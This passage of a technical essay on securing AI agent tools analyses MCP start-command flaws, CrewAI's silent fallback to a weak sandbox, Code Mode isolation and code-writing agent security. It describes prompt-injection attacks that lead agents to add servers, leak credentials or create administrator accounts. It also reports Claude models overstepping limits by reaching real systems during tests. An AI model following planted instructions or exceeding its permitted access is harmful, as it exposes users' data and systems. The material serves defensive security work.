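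This is right about what a wrapper can achieve, but developers may get less protection in practice. The people who wrote Semantic Kernel's validator knew that their filter might run hostile code, and still chose a kind of check that tends to fail. Liu and colleagues had seen much the same in PandasAI, a library for asking questions about tables of data. Its developers had restricted the keywords and functions that generated code could use, but the researchers got round the restrictions. After LlamaIndex's developers fixed the flaw that the team reported, the team found a way past the fix.

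We can't calculate a failure rate from these cases, because researchers publish the wrappers they break and rarely mention the ones they can't. Liu and colleagues come closest to a rate, having found the 20 flaws in ten of the 11 frameworks. The exception, Auto-GPT, ran generated code in separate containers. All 11 had some chain leading to a function that runs code, so the result applies to frameworks of that kind, as they were when the team examined them.

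Many of those frameworks were also harder to secure than the hotel search. PandasAI, for example, has the model write Python and then runs it. A developer can reduce a hotel search to a city name and treat the name as data, but can't do that with an argument that is supposed to be a program. Advice to write a better wrapper is therefore much less useful for these products.

The file-transfer repair is also awkward for the defenders because it made the system safer by undoing the wrapping. They would call that good tool selection, while a critic would say it proves that wrapping makes code execution more dangerous. The exposed version was more dangerous than a helper that only developers could call, but it added no danger compared with a raw shell on the host, since an agent with such a shell could already write the file.

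Some critics would go further and say that a wrapped primitive can be more dangerous than a raw one. This is true only if people treat the wrapped version differently, for instance by running `search_hotels` on a server with customer records, where they would never have put a raw `eval` tool. It is hard to argue that the code itself is more dangerous, because the worst an attacker could do through the hotel search was to run any code, and a raw `eval` tool allows that from the start.

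That is plausible, but neither Semantic Kernel case tests it. The 2024 study offers one small comparison. Liu and colleagues found flaws in Griptape's `Calculator` and in `PythonInterpreter`, a tool from the Lagent framework. Both tools ran the model's code without checking it, but only `Calculator` had a name that could mislead.

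## Two disputed examples: starting MCP servers and running code in CrewAI

Microsoft acknowledged the flaws in Semantic Kernel and fixed them. In two other cases from 2026, the maintainers of the shared code replied that it worked as designed or as documented. One case is about how an agent program starts an MCP server on its own machine, and the other is about a CrewAI tool that ran Python. In both, people disagreed about whether the maintainers of the shared code or the developers who build products on it are responsible for making code execution safe.

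### How an agent program starts a local server

An MCP server can run on the same machine as the agent program or on a remote one. Local servers normally use stdio (standard input and output), the text channels through which programs exchange data. The security firm Cantina quotes the protocol's specification for stdio: "the client launches the MCP server as a subprocess". The client is the part of the agent program that communicates using MCP, and a subprocess is a program that another program starts.

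The client needs to know which program to start, so it takes a command from its configuration. If `search_logs` came from a local MCP server, the setting might look like this in MCP's official Python kit:

```python
StdioServerParameters(
    command="python",
    args=["log_server.py"],
)
```

The kit starts Python with that file and connects to it, and the client can then request its list of tools. The command therefore runs before the model receives information about any of that server's tools.

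If the configuration names a program that isn't an MCP server, the kit still runs it and only then returns an error. This does little harm when the person who writes the configuration owns the machine, since they could have run the command anyway. In *MCP 2026-07-28*, an article for the foundation that now governs the protocol, Jaiswal (2026) describes this as MCP's original setting, in which a single application, such as Claude Desktop, talked to a server on the same computer.

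But a developer might put the agent program on a public website and add a settings page where visitors can connect their own MCP servers. If the page's code copies a visitor's text into `command` and `args`, the visitor can run programs on the company's machine. Keeping the program separate from its arguments fixed build (b), but it doesn't help here because the visitor supplies both.

### What OX Security found

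OX Security published its research on this step on 15 April 2026. According to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, the four researchers began in November 2025 and made more than 30 disclosures to vendors and maintainers. They looked for products in which an outsider could influence the start command, and they ran commands on six live platforms with paying customers.

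OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* describes four ways to reach the start command. The products below all have CVE numbers, which the security industry uses to catalogue individual flaws.

| How an outsider could set the command | Products with a CVE number | What would repair it |
|---|---|---|
| A settings page or network request that accepted any command | GPT Researcher, LiteLLM, Agent Zero, LangBot, Fay, Bisheng, Jaaz, Langchain-Chatchat | Let users choose only from complete commands that the developer wrote |
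| A settings page that restricted the program but not what its arguments could do | Upsonic, Flowise | Fix the arguments as well as the program |
| A settings file that the agent could edit | Windsurf | Keep the file out of the agent's reach, or have the user approve the exact command |
| A connection type that the settings page didn't offer but the server still accepted | DocsGPT | Refuse that connection type on the server |

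Flowise is the most instructive of these because its developers knew about the risk. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* explains that the developers allowed only certain programs and removed special characters. But some of the allowed programs can run other commands when given certain arguments, so the allowlist restricted much less than it seemed to.

The researchers also submitted a harmless test entry to 11 public directories of MCP servers, and nine accepted it without a security review. Anyone who installs a local server from such a directory runs the server author's code, even if the start command is what the author intended.

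Reports disagree about how many CVEs there are, mostly because the list grew. OX Security's April announcement, *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers*, gave 10, but it printed the same CVE number for Bisheng and Jaaz, so only nine were different. On 20 April, The Hacker News (2026) also wrote 10 but listed 11, because it added Flowise. By August the advisory had 12, with a new CVE number for LangBot and a separate one for Jaaz, while the announcement still said 10. The advisory also lists five related flaws that other researchers had reported separately, so a total above 12 probably includes some of those. Five of OX's own entries, including one for the popular framework LangFlow, still had no CVE number.

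The exposure figures are much less certain. OX's headline gives 150 million downloads and up to 200,000 servers. According to VentureBeat, the researchers extrapolated the 200,000 from 7,000 servers they found on public internet addresses with stdio active. Some of these servers may run only commands their owners wrote, which is the intended use of stdio, so the estimate doesn't show how many servers let an outsider set the command. Downloads are a poor measure too, since one team may download the same package many times.

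bdtechtalks also overstated the estimate in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, reporting more than 200,000 public servers when OX's figure for public servers was 7,000. Smimite, in *The 'mother of all AI supply chains' advisory*, found the report worth reading but thought its headline framed "a narrower technical finding than a casual reader might assume". The six live platforms and 12 numbered flaws are better evidence, because the researchers identified a specific way to attack in each case.

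### Anthropic's answer

OX Security suggested two changes to the official kits. The first would have developers write a list of permitted commands and let users choose only from that list. The second would add a setting, with "unsafe" in its name, to mark code that allows arbitrary commands.

Anthropic declined to change the design. VentureBeat reports that the company's only on-the-record comment is the word "expected". In OX's summary, Anthropic replied that the current behaviour is a secure default and that developers are responsible for checking the input. Anthropic was no longer the protocol's sole custodian by then, because it had donated the protocol in December 2025, a month before OX first contacted the company.

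The MCP project's documents explain the reasoning better. Its *Security Policy* says that a malicious local server "already has arbitrary code execution by virtue of being run". It adds, "The SDK's [software development kit's] stdio transport is not a sandbox." The project's *Security Best Practices* describes stdio as "not inherently vulnerable" and recommends it for local servers because it limits access to the client that started them.

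Under the same guidance, a client that offers one-click installation of local servers must show the user the whole command, warn that it may be dangerous, and wait for approval. Delimarsky (2025) proposed this rule to the project in July 2025, before OX's research, in *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation*. The proposal acknowledged that users might still approve malicious commands and that some clients might implement the approval dialog badly.

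An approval dialog protects a user from someone else's configuration, but it doesn't protect a company from visitors to its website, because a visitor who enters a harmful command will also approve it. Most of the products in OX's table needed a rule about who may enter commands.

Nine days after OX's first contact, Anthropic updated its security guidance, telling developers to use stdio adapters with caution. "This change didn't fix anything," the researchers told VentureBeat. Carter Rees, an AI executive at the company Reputation, called the update "a meaningful step" but argued that "guidance is not an architectural control."

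The protocol's large revision in July 2026 doesn't seem to have settled the matter. Jaiswal's migration guide has sections on sessions, extensions, authorisation and retired features, but none on the start command. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the revision moves still more enforcement from the protocol to developers.

### Who owes the check?

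OX's argument is mostly about scale. "Developers are not security engineers," its researchers said in ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector*. They thought it unreasonable to expect tens of thousands of developers to each find and fix the same problem. When a dozen teams misuse an interface in much the same way, the interface is probably part of the cause. As with Semantic Kernel, one fix in the shared code would also reach many products.

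The reply is that the kit receives a program name and some arguments, which don't show whether an administrator or a stranger typed them. Only the product can check who has logged in and what that person is allowed to do. A kit that blocked unfamiliar programs would also block legitimate servers, since its job is to start whatever server a developer has written.

VentureBeat adds an argument for Anthropic's side, which is that restricting what stdio can start might just move the danger into the program it starts. Flowise's experience supports this. It also counts against one version of OX's proposal, because a list that permits `python` with any arguments permits almost anything. The proposal works only if every entry on the list is a complete command, including arguments.

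Other companies besides Anthropic rejected the report. OX Security names LangChain, FastMCP, NVIDIA and several makers of coding assistants among those that regarded the behaviour as expected. Some said their products exist to let users run code, others that they only supply the transport layer or that the code runs in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox keeps an attacker away from other users' data, but notes that the attacker could still use its computing power to mine cryptocurrency.

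The product has to decide who may set the command, because no layer beneath it can. But the kit could make the danger more obvious. Python's own functions for starting programs also run whatever they receive, but a developer who calls one knows that they are starting a program, whereas `StdioServerParameters` sounds like a set of connection settings. Adding a setting with "unsafe" in its name would be an easy improvement, since a reviewer could search the code for it. It wouldn't have protected everyone, because one of the existing fields is already called `command`, and Flowise's developers understood the risk well enough to write an allowlist.

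The case is weaker evidence about agents. Of the 12 numbered flaws, only Windsurf's began with text that a model read. Windsurf is a coding assistant whose agent could edit the file that lists its MCP servers. An instruction planted in a web page could lead the agent to add a server, which Windsurf then started without asking the user. OX found related weaknesses in Cursor, Claude Code and other assistants, but those required at least one action from the user. In the other 11 numbered flaws, the attacker could reach the start command through a settings page or a network request, so the same mistake could occur in software without a language model.

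OX's research shows that a shared layer can hide code execution from the developers who build on it, but not that giving a model a named tool is dangerous. Even in Windsurf's case, the agent only edited a file. The harm came from what another part of the program did with that file, much as it did with Semantic Kernel's download helper.

### CrewAI's missing container

CrewAI is a framework for building teams of agents. Its Code Interpreter tool ran Python code for them, as its name makes clear. The tool was meant to run that code inside Docker, software that runs programs in containers with limited access to the host machine.

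Yarden Porat of the security company Cyata reported four flaws in CrewAI. The CERT Coordination Center, a US body that helps researchers and vendors disclose flaws, described them in *CrewAI contains multiple vulnerabilities including SSRF, RCE and local file read* (2026), first published on 30 March. An attacker could use prompt injection to exploit the flaws together against an agent that had the Code Interpreter tool.

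Two of the four were ordinary failures to check an argument. A tool that loaded JSON files accepted any path, so it could read private files on the server. Some search tools accepted any web address, so they could fetch material from internal services that outsiders can't normally reach. Checking the path or address before using it fixes both problems.

The other two concerned Docker. If the tool couldn't reach Docker, it ran the code anyway, in a fallback environment called SandboxPython, which relied on a blocklist of modules to restrict Python from within. The list left out `ctypes`, which lets Python call C functions, and code could use it to escape the restrictions. *CVE-2026-2275* (2026), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, rates the flaw's severity at 9.6 out of 10.

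Suppose an agent uses such a tool every morning to calculate average response times from the company's logs. One night Docker fails to restart after an update. The next morning the tool definition is unchanged, and the agent sends the same code and gets the right averages, so nobody notices a problem. But if text from a stranger in the logs leads the model to write harmful code, that code will now run outside a container.

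This makes a silent loss of isolation harder to find than a bad argument check. A tester can try a forbidden path on any machine and see whether the file loader refuses it. But testing the Code Interpreter tool on a machine where Docker is running would show only that the container works, not what happens when Docker is down. Better argument checks could not have replaced the container, because the argument was itself a program. If a team had worked out the worst case by assuming that code ran inside the container, its answer would have been wrong once Docker stopped.

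The direct fix is to refuse to run code when the isolation is missing, which is called failing closed. The agent would then stop working whenever Docker does, which CrewAI's developers may have wanted to avoid. But people notice an outage, whereas a switch to a weaker environment goes unnoticed when the agent still returns a successful answer.

CrewAI's maintainers admitted that leaving `ctypes` off the blocklist was an oversight and planned to add it, but at first they defended the fallback. They said that their documentation described it and that users who needed strict isolation should make sure Docker was available. CERT Coordination Center had written that CrewAI didn't properly check that Docker was still running. The maintainers replied that the tool checked at the start of every run. Both can be right, since the check didn't stop the code from running in the weaker environment.

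The maintainers conceded that the "silent fallback" could surprise people and said they were considering an option to fail closed. No complete patch existed when the note first appeared, so CERT advised users to disable the tool where possible and to monitor Docker.

By 20 May, when CERT revised the note, the maintainers had removed the whole tool, including its Docker sandbox, and were telling users to run code in external sandboxes such as E2B or Daytona. They had also added shared checks on file paths and web addresses to more than 20 tools. A developer can still switch off the path protection, but only through a setting with "allow unsafe paths" in its name, which is close to what OX had wanted from Anthropic.

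CrewAI's first defence, like Anthropic's, left developers to supply a protection that the shared code did not guarantee. It was weaker than Anthropic's because CrewAI's tool had just detected that Docker was unavailable and ran the code anyway, whereas MCP's kit can't determine who typed a command. CrewAI also offered its tool as a way to run code in a sandbox, while MCP's policy states plainly that its transport isn't one. A developer could have monitored Docker separately, as CERT advised, but Docker might still have stopped between the developer's check and the tool's next run.

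Now that the tool is gone, the duty belongs to whoever writes the code that calls the external sandbox. If that code runs the model's Python locally whenever the sandbox service doesn't respond, it will have the same flaw.

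## The case that isolation decides, not the wrapper

CrewAI's final advice is to run code in an external sandbox, and some security teams would give the same advice to anyone whose agent runs code. They argue that a useful agent needs general code and that checks inside the application can't reliably control such code, so the limits have to be outside the application. If they are right, whether the model is given a raw shell or a tool named `search_logs` matters little, and the developer should assume that an attacker's code will eventually run and decide in advance what it can reach.

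### Why agents need general code

Coding agents are the clearest case. An agent that fixes a bug has to run the program to check the fix, and nobody can list the necessary commands in advance. *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk*, from the chipmaker NVIDIA, describes coding agents as running arbitrary code "by design".

Agents with more ordinary jobs can also benefit from writing code. Normally, every tool definition takes up space in the text the model reads, and every result passes through the model before the next step. If the log agent had to compare timeouts in 40 folders, the model would request 40 searches and read 40 answers. If it could write code, it could run the searches in one loop and read only the final comparison.

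*Beyond Plain MCP* (Rai, 2026) compared ordinary tool calls with model-written code that calls the tools, using a mock company with 12 MCP servers and 42 tools. Three open-weight models attempted 119 tasks both ways. Rai did the code runs first with a short description of what each tool returns, then without.

| Model | Success with ordinary calls | Success with code | Success with code, results not described | Tokens saved by code, results described |
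|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% | 84% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% | 70% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% | 90% |

The 119 tasks came from only 21 templates. Qwen's and Nemotron's gains on a combined score for success, tokens and speed held up after Rai allowed for this, but Gemma's could be due to chance. Rai also cites a comparison in which code matched or beat ordinary calls for 11 of 14 models.

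Without the descriptions, Gemma and Nemotron did worse with code than with ordinary calls, probably because a model that writes several steps at once has to guess what the first tool will return. So general code is useful, but it still depends on good tool descriptions. Rai measured these gains while running the scripts in an ordinary process with resource limits, not in a container.

### Why NVIDIA puts the limit outside the application

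NVIDIA has argued for isolation since December 2024, when its *Sandboxing Agentic AI Workflows with WebAssembly* called filters and restricted versions of Python "rarely sufficient". In November 2025, its *How Code Execution Drives Key Risks in Agentic AI Systems* went further, calling containment "the only scalable solution".

The second article describes a flaw in PandasAI, whose restrictions Liu and colleagues had also bypassed. The library filtered the model's Python before running it, but the code could still reach dangerous functions through other libraries that the trusted ones had imported. The maintainers added a language-model check and an extension that runs the code in a container. NVIDIA expects attackers to get past the check and recommends the extension, because a container limits the damage even when a filter misses something.

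The January 2026 guidance explains why checks inside the application are not enough. Suppose the log agent has a tool that runs a Python script. The wrapper can inspect the code and its arguments before the script starts, but the running script can start another program, which the wrapper can't monitor or control. The operating system handles every attempt to open a file or a network connection, whichever program makes it, so a rule enforced there also covers programs the wrapper's author didn't anticipate.

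NVIDIA treats three such rules as mandatory:

- Block network connections except to known, approved places.
- Block writing to files outside the agent's working folder.
- Block writing to configuration files, even inside that folder.

The last rule exists because configuration files often contain commands that another program later runs outside the sandbox. Windsurf's list of MCP servers was such a file.

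This reasoning applies much less to build (c), the log search that calls a library function. That build starts no other program and runs no model-written code, so it doesn't leave the same gap in the wrapper's checks. A sandbox would still help if the function had a bug, but it wouldn't be the main protection. Where the tool's argument is itself a program, as in PandasAI, the case for isolation is very strong.

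In *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, the security company Trail of Bits ranks sandboxing above tools that validate their input, and those tools above lists of safe commands.

### Containers, isolates and virtual machines

Sandboxes differ mainly in how much they share with the host machine.

| Sandbox | What it blocks | What it shares with the host | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Container | Files, processes and networks that the developer hasn't made available | The kernel | Hundreds of milliseconds to start and hundreds of megabytes of memory |
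| V8 isolate | Files, and any network access the host program doesn't allow | The kernel and often the process | A few milliseconds and a few megabytes |
| Virtual machine | Everything on the host that the developer hasn't connected | The hardware | Starting a whole operating system |

The kernel is the part of an operating system that handles files, memory and network connections for every program. Because a container uses the host's kernel, a kernel bug can let code escape. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who takes control of that kernel still has to find a flaw in the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machine, to reach the host. A third option, gVisor, gives a container a separate kernel that runs as an ordinary program. NVIDIA prefers gVisor to a plain container but thinks it may be weaker than a virtual machine.

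V8 is the JavaScript engine in Google Chrome, and an isolate is a separate instance of it. Cloudflare uses isolates because they take so few resources to create that it can make one for a single snippet of code and then throw it away. Varda, Pai and Gupta concede in *Sandboxing AI agents, 100x faster* that security bugs are more common in V8 than in typical hypervisors. Cloudflare therefore runs the whole process inside a second sandbox that blocks all access to files and the network.

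An isolate suits short JavaScript programs. It can't replace the shell in build (d), which needs a container, a virtual machine or an operating-system sandbox like the one in Claude Code. For jobs like drawing charts, NVIDIA's 2024 article suggests running the model's Python in the user's browser. An attacker's code would then run inside the browser's sandbox and couldn't reach the company's server or its other users.

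### Code Mode

Varda and Pai wrote their account of tool calls to introduce Code Mode, Cloudflare's system for letting a model write code that uses MCP tools. The agent program first fetches the tool definitions from the MCP server, as it would for ordinary calls. Cloudflare's software then turns each definition into a function in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript with declared types. For the original log search, the result would look roughly like this:

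```typescript
declare const codemode: {
  /** Count the lines that match a pattern in a folder of logs. */
  search_logs: (input: { pattern: string; folder: string }) => Promise<any>;
};
```

`any` means the tool could return anything. The original definition didn't describe the result, so the conversion couldn't be more specific. This kind of missing information hurt two of Rai's three models.

The model reads this text and gets a single tool, which runs code. To compare three sets of logs, it could write:

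```javascript
async () => {
  const counts = {};
  for (const folder of ["web", "mail", "billing"]) {
    counts[folder] = await codemode.search_logs({ pattern: "timeout", folder });
  }
  return counts;
}
```

The agent program starts a new isolate with no network access and runs the code there. Inside the isolate, `search_logs` is a binding, Cloudflare's term for a stand-in for the real tool. When the code calls it, the binding passes the request to the agent program, which adds the access key and sends the request to the MCP server. The count comes back the same way. After the last search, the model receives the three counts.

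The code never holds the access key, so it can't leak the key. It also can't contact a server the attacker chooses. Varda and Pai prefer bindings to filtering network traffic, because filtering requires working out which traffic an agent legitimately needs, while a binding offers only the functions someone put in it.

In the hotel search, the model called a tool, which then ran Python. Code Mode reverses that order, so the model's code runs first and then calls the tools. The isolate therefore protects the machine from the model's code, but it doesn't protect the tools. If `search_logs` is build (b), an attacker's pattern still reaches a shell on the log server, which is outside the isolate. The developer has to repair that function just as if the model had called it directly.

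Varda and colleagues, who promote isolation, also recommend connecting an isolate to a service through a wrapper that contains only the functions the developer wants to allow. They argue that a filter on web requests would have to interpret every header and parameter correctly to be safe. OWASP makes much the same argument for narrow tools.

### Permissions behind the code

Cloudflare also uses Code Mode for its own services, which have more than 2,500 operations. Cloudflare calculates that describing each one as a tool would take 1.17 million tokens. Its server instead offers two tools, one that searches the list of operations and one that runs code that calls them. Their definitions take about 1,000 tokens. Users choose permissions when they connect, and the server limits the agent to those permissions.

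Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns, "Code execution does not replace authorization." It tells developers to enforce permissions and approvals before anything changes, either inside the tools or in the host function that passes requests on.

With Code Mode, the agent program can no longer decide which calls need approval by looking at the name of the tool the model called. Suppose a team requires approval for `delete_logs` but not for `search_logs`. Both now arrive inside a call to the same code-running tool. Someone who approves that call has to read the program, including any loop that controls how many folders are deleted. A check inside `delete_logs` itself still works, because every request to that tool has to pass through it.

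A tool's label doesn't necessarily account for the other tools its code calls. *DADL* (Dunkel, 2026) describes a format for large tool libraries that labels each tool as read, write, admin or dangerous. A tool in this format can contain code that calls other tools, but the format doesn't specify what happens when a tool labelled "read" calls one labelled "dangerous". Dunkel suggests that a cautious system should apply the strictest label in the chain of calls.

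### Attacks that stayed inside the sandbox

In February 2026, Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues compared ordinary MCP with the code-writing approach in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*. They ran 34 tasks across ten MCP servers, testing each task with OpenAI's GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini. The agents that wrote code used fewer tokens and finished sooner on average. They usually needed one or two program runs, while ordinary agents often needed dozens of turns.

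Work quality was about the same in most settings. The code-writing agents did worse on some three-server tasks, typically because their program omitted a condition. An ordinary agent could notice such a problem partway through and adjust. The code-writing agents also had more unusually slow runs, mostly while searching for tools.

Felendler and colleagues then listed 16 classes of attack on agents that write code, from misleading tool names to attempts to escape the sandbox. They tested four attacks on a database that controlled access to doors, using GPT-4o and GPT-4.1. They counted an attack as successful if the agent departed from its expected behaviour, for example by running an unintended query or making an unauthorised change.

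| What the attacker controlled | What went wrong | Also worked with ordinary tool calls? |
|---|---|---|
| A file describing the database | The agent listed people with access to other doors instead of the one the user asked about | Yes |
| A tool's description | The agent kept retrying a query that could never succeed | Yes |
| A tool's result | The agent reported another person's access | No |
| A tool's error message | The agent created an administrator account with access to every door | No |

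The two "no" answers probably overstate the difference. In the third attack, a lookup tool returned the wrong person's pass key, and the agent's code used it in the next query. An ordinary agent would receive the same key and have no obvious way to tell that it was wrong. Felendler and colleagues don't explain why an ordinary agent would be safe.

For the fourth attack, they say that ordinary MCP treats an error message only as feedback, whereas the code-writing agent uses it to write a new program. But an ordinary agent's model also reads error messages, and could follow an instruction in one by calling the account tool next. The result may depend on how these particular agents handled errors.

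An ordinary agent is still easier to interrupt than one that writes code. It returns to the model after each call, so a person or a program can stop it between steps. A code-writing agent can make many calls before anyone looks at the result.

The sandbox couldn't have prevented the false answers or the new administrator account, because in each case the agent used tools it was allowed to use, and the damage happened in a database outside the sandbox. The endless retries also came from outside the sandbox, where the agent kept writing new programs. A limit on attempts would stop them. Rai's agents, for example, could run at most three scripts per task.

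The administrator account is simple to fix. An agent that answers questions about who can open a door doesn't need tools that create users or grant access. If it needs them for other work, the tools should reject any change that an authorized person hasn't requested. The wrong pass key is harder to fix because the attacker controls the tool that supplies the facts. The developer could look up the person and their doors in a single query to a trusted database, so no key has to pass through the agent.

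Felendler and colleagues' own defence combines a sandbox with checks on the code and a second model that looks for planted instructions before and after each run. It blocked all four attacks in every trial, though they didn't test it against attackers who knew how it worked. They also didn't test whether code could escape the sandbox, read files outside its limits or exhaust the machine's resources. Their results therefore show which harms a sandbox misses, but not how well it stops the harms it is designed for.

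### What Anthropic gained from sandboxing

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it changed files, ran commands or used the network. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users approved about 93% of these requests. After Anthropic added an operating-system sandbox that let most commands run without approval, requests fell by 84%.

The 84% measures convenience, and Anthropic gives no figure for attacks that the sandbox stopped. Fewer requests might improve security if people read the remaining ones more carefully, but the 84% doesn't show that they do.

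An internal exercise gives a better reason for the sandbox. In February 2026 an Anthropic researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with instructions that included a malicious step. The company then ran the same instructions 25 times, and in 24 of those runs Claude sent the colleague's cloud credentials to an outside address. Because the instructions came from the user, the model had little basis for flagging them. Anthropic concludes that only limits on files and network access would have stopped the attack.

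Isolation requires limits on both network and file access. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) explains that an agent with open network access could send away any secret file it can read. An agent that can change any file could alter the system to escape the sandbox, and then use the network.

Claude Code's sandbox limits only shell commands and the programs they start. Anthropic notes that the built-in file tools, MCP servers and hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments) still run directly on the host. Semantic Kernel's download helper was dangerous because it also ran outside the sandbox it served. A developer can close this gap by running the whole agent program inside a container or virtual machine.

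### Harm through a permitted route

Even a complete boundary needs openings for the agent to do much. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine that can contact only approved internet addresses, which have to include Anthropic's own service. An outside researcher showed that instructions hidden in a file could make Claude upload the user's other files to an attacker's account on that service.

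The network filter checked where the traffic was going and let it through. "The sandbox worked perfectly, and yet the data was exfiltrated," Anthropic writes. The company fixed the flaw by having a proxy, which all this traffic passes through, accept only requests that carry the virtual machine's own session token, so a request made with an attacker's key now fails.

The repair is a form of authorisation: the original rule allowed the agent to use a service, and the new one also checks on whose behalf each request is made. Anthropic now thinks of approving an address as granting every function available there. By that standard, adding an address to the list is a lot like giving the agent new tools, and the developer should examine it just as carefully.

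Anthropic built the filter that failed. The company reports that standard components, such as hypervisors and gVisor, held up across its products, but its own additions around them had flaws. That is a good reason to use an established sandbox, though the developer still has to write the rules that connect it to a company's files and services.

NVIDIA's *Four Ways to Deploy More Secure AI Agents*, from July 2026, recommends both isolation and narrower tools. It lists eight controls in rough order of importance. Restricting who can use the agent is first, running commands only in a sandbox is second, and giving the agent only the tools its job requires is sixth. It also tells developers to avoid command-line tools wherever possible. The ranking supports the view that isolation matters more than the wrapper, but it doesn't support leaving out the wrapper's checks.

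Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Companies that tested Claude Cowork found their security software couldn't monitor activity inside the virtual machine. Anthropic now lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, though it admits this isn't the same as live monitoring.

### Isolation that wasn't there

All of this assumes the sandbox is switched on and set up correctly. CrewAI's tool ran code without its container when Docker was unavailable. In another set of cases, the people running the agents believed an environment was isolated when it had been connected to the internet from the start.

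In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity tests, in which a model tries to break into a practice target. According to the instructions, the model had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. One outside partner had built all the tests, and Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that the error followed a misunderstanding between the partner and Anthropic.

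Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents in July, after searching about 141,000 test runs. That search missed some runs, and the company didn't find the fourth incident, which dated from January, until August. The individual runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours, long enough for an automatic check to detect the connection.

The company blames the models as well as the setup. It found that they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. But it also believes that none of the incidents would have occurred if the environments had been isolated as intended. This supports the case for isolation, because a working boundary would have contained the models despite their bad judgement. The incidents also mean that a statement in a prompt or contract that a system is isolated is no evidence that it is.

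A separate incident in a UK government test doesn't belong with these four because no isolation had failed. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

Testing the boundary from inside can catch a connection left open by mistake. Before each run, the environment can try to connect to an outside address that should be blocked, and block the agent from starting if the connection succeeds. It can repeat the test during long runs in case a setting changes. It can test file access the same way, by trying to read a file that the agent should never see.

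Developers who use somebody else's sandbox need such tests even more, because they often can't inspect how it works. Willison (2026) praises Anthropic's account of its sandboxes for this reason. He complains that most sandbox products lack thorough documentation, which makes it hard to know how far to trust them.

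## Whether the accepted arguments can still run arbitrary code

Even with a working sandbox, people disagree about whether a tool such as `search_logs` can do less than a shell or exactly as much.

Let E(t) be the set of all effects that a tool t can cause with the arguments it accepts. An effect is anything a call changes or reveals, such as deleting a file or returning a password. A wrapper w narrows a primitive p only if E(w) is a proper subset of E(p), meaning that the wrapper can cause only effects that the primitive can cause, and not all of them.

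The word "some" makes this a strict test. If a million ordinary values only make the tool count lines and one hostile value makes it delete a folder, E(t) includes deleting the folder. Because the sets contain effects rather than commands, refusing one command does not change E(t) if another accepted argument has the same effect. The comparison is fair only if both tools run under the same account and in the same sandbox.

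A tool can pass the test and still be unsafe. For example, a tool that can do everything a shell can except restart the machine would pass, because it allows less than a shell does.

### The log-search builds

Build (a) is the primitive, so E(a) contains everything that the agent program's account can do through a shell.

Build (b) lets the model run the same commands as (a). For any command, (b) accepts some string that makes its shell run it, and the model could have typed the same command into (a).

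Build (c) returns the number of matching lines in one folder. If it accepts regular expressions (a notation for describing text), some patterns take so long to match that a single call can tie up the processor. Someone who sees the counts could also work out what a confidential line says by repeated guessing. A shell can do all of this and can also delete files, so E(c) is a proper subset of E(a). A time limit fixes the slow patterns, but the risk of guessing is a reason to keep secrets out of the folder.

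The repaired version of (b), which starts `grep` directly with a list of arguments, falls between the two, because `grep` treats a pattern that starts with a dash as an option. How much this matters depends on the program's options. `grep` has no option that starts another program, but some other search programs do.

Anthropic's official Git server for MCP had this flaw. Git records the versions of a project's files, and the server's `git_diff` tool compared two versions. Cyata's *How We Found Code Execution in Anthropic’s Official Git MCP Server* explains that the tool passed the model's value straight to Git. One of Git's options writes the output to a file, so `git_diff` could overwrite any file that the server's account could change.

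According to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68144* (2025), the repaired tool refuses values that start with a dash and checks that the value names a real version in the project. A log search tool can't as easily refuse search patterns that start with a dash, because people may need to search for them. The developer can instead use the `grep` option that marks the next argument as a pattern, and accept only folders on an allowlist. The resulting tool can do little more than (c).

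### Tools in combination

An agent usually has several tools and can call them in any order, so we have to consider everything it can do with them together. An agent with a raw shell can still do everything the shell allows, even if its `search_logs` tool is perfectly restricted.

Tools can also do more together than separately. Suppose one tool saves text to a folder and another runs scripts from it. Alone, the first can't run anything, and the second can run only scripts the developer put there. An agent with both can run any code the model writes. *Agent Smith in Action* (2026), a study that scanned 10,121 MCP servers, includes a working example of this combination.

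The Git server had a similar problem. Its `git_init` tool could turn any folder into a Git project. Cyata's researchers couldn't run code with the server alone. But Git will run commands listed in a project's settings file, so an agent that could also write files could run code. Many coding assistants can write files, through Anthropic's file server or a built-in tool.

Anthropic closed Cyata's first report as informative in June 2025. It reopened the case in July, after a second report that included the combination and the `git_diff` flaw. The maintainers then removed `git_init` because, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-68143* (2025), the server was meant to work only with existing projects. NVIDIA's rule about configuration files would also break the combination, by stopping the file-writing tool from changing Git's settings.

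A reviewer who approves tools one at a time can easily miss such a combination, especially when the tools come from different servers. *Parasites in the Toolchain* (2025) examined 1,360 MCP servers for the three kinds of tool that a data-stealing attack needs: those that read outside text, those that read private data and those that send data over the network. It found at least one kind in 370 servers, but all three in only two. An agent connected to several servers could have all three without anyone noticing.

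Wu and colleagues confirmed 365 flaws in agent apps, and 302 of them (83%) required more than one tool, according to *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (Schneider, Faujdar and colleagues, 2026). The share is probably lower among agents in general, because Wu and colleagues included only apps that could use several tools together and designed their program to look for multi-tool sequences.

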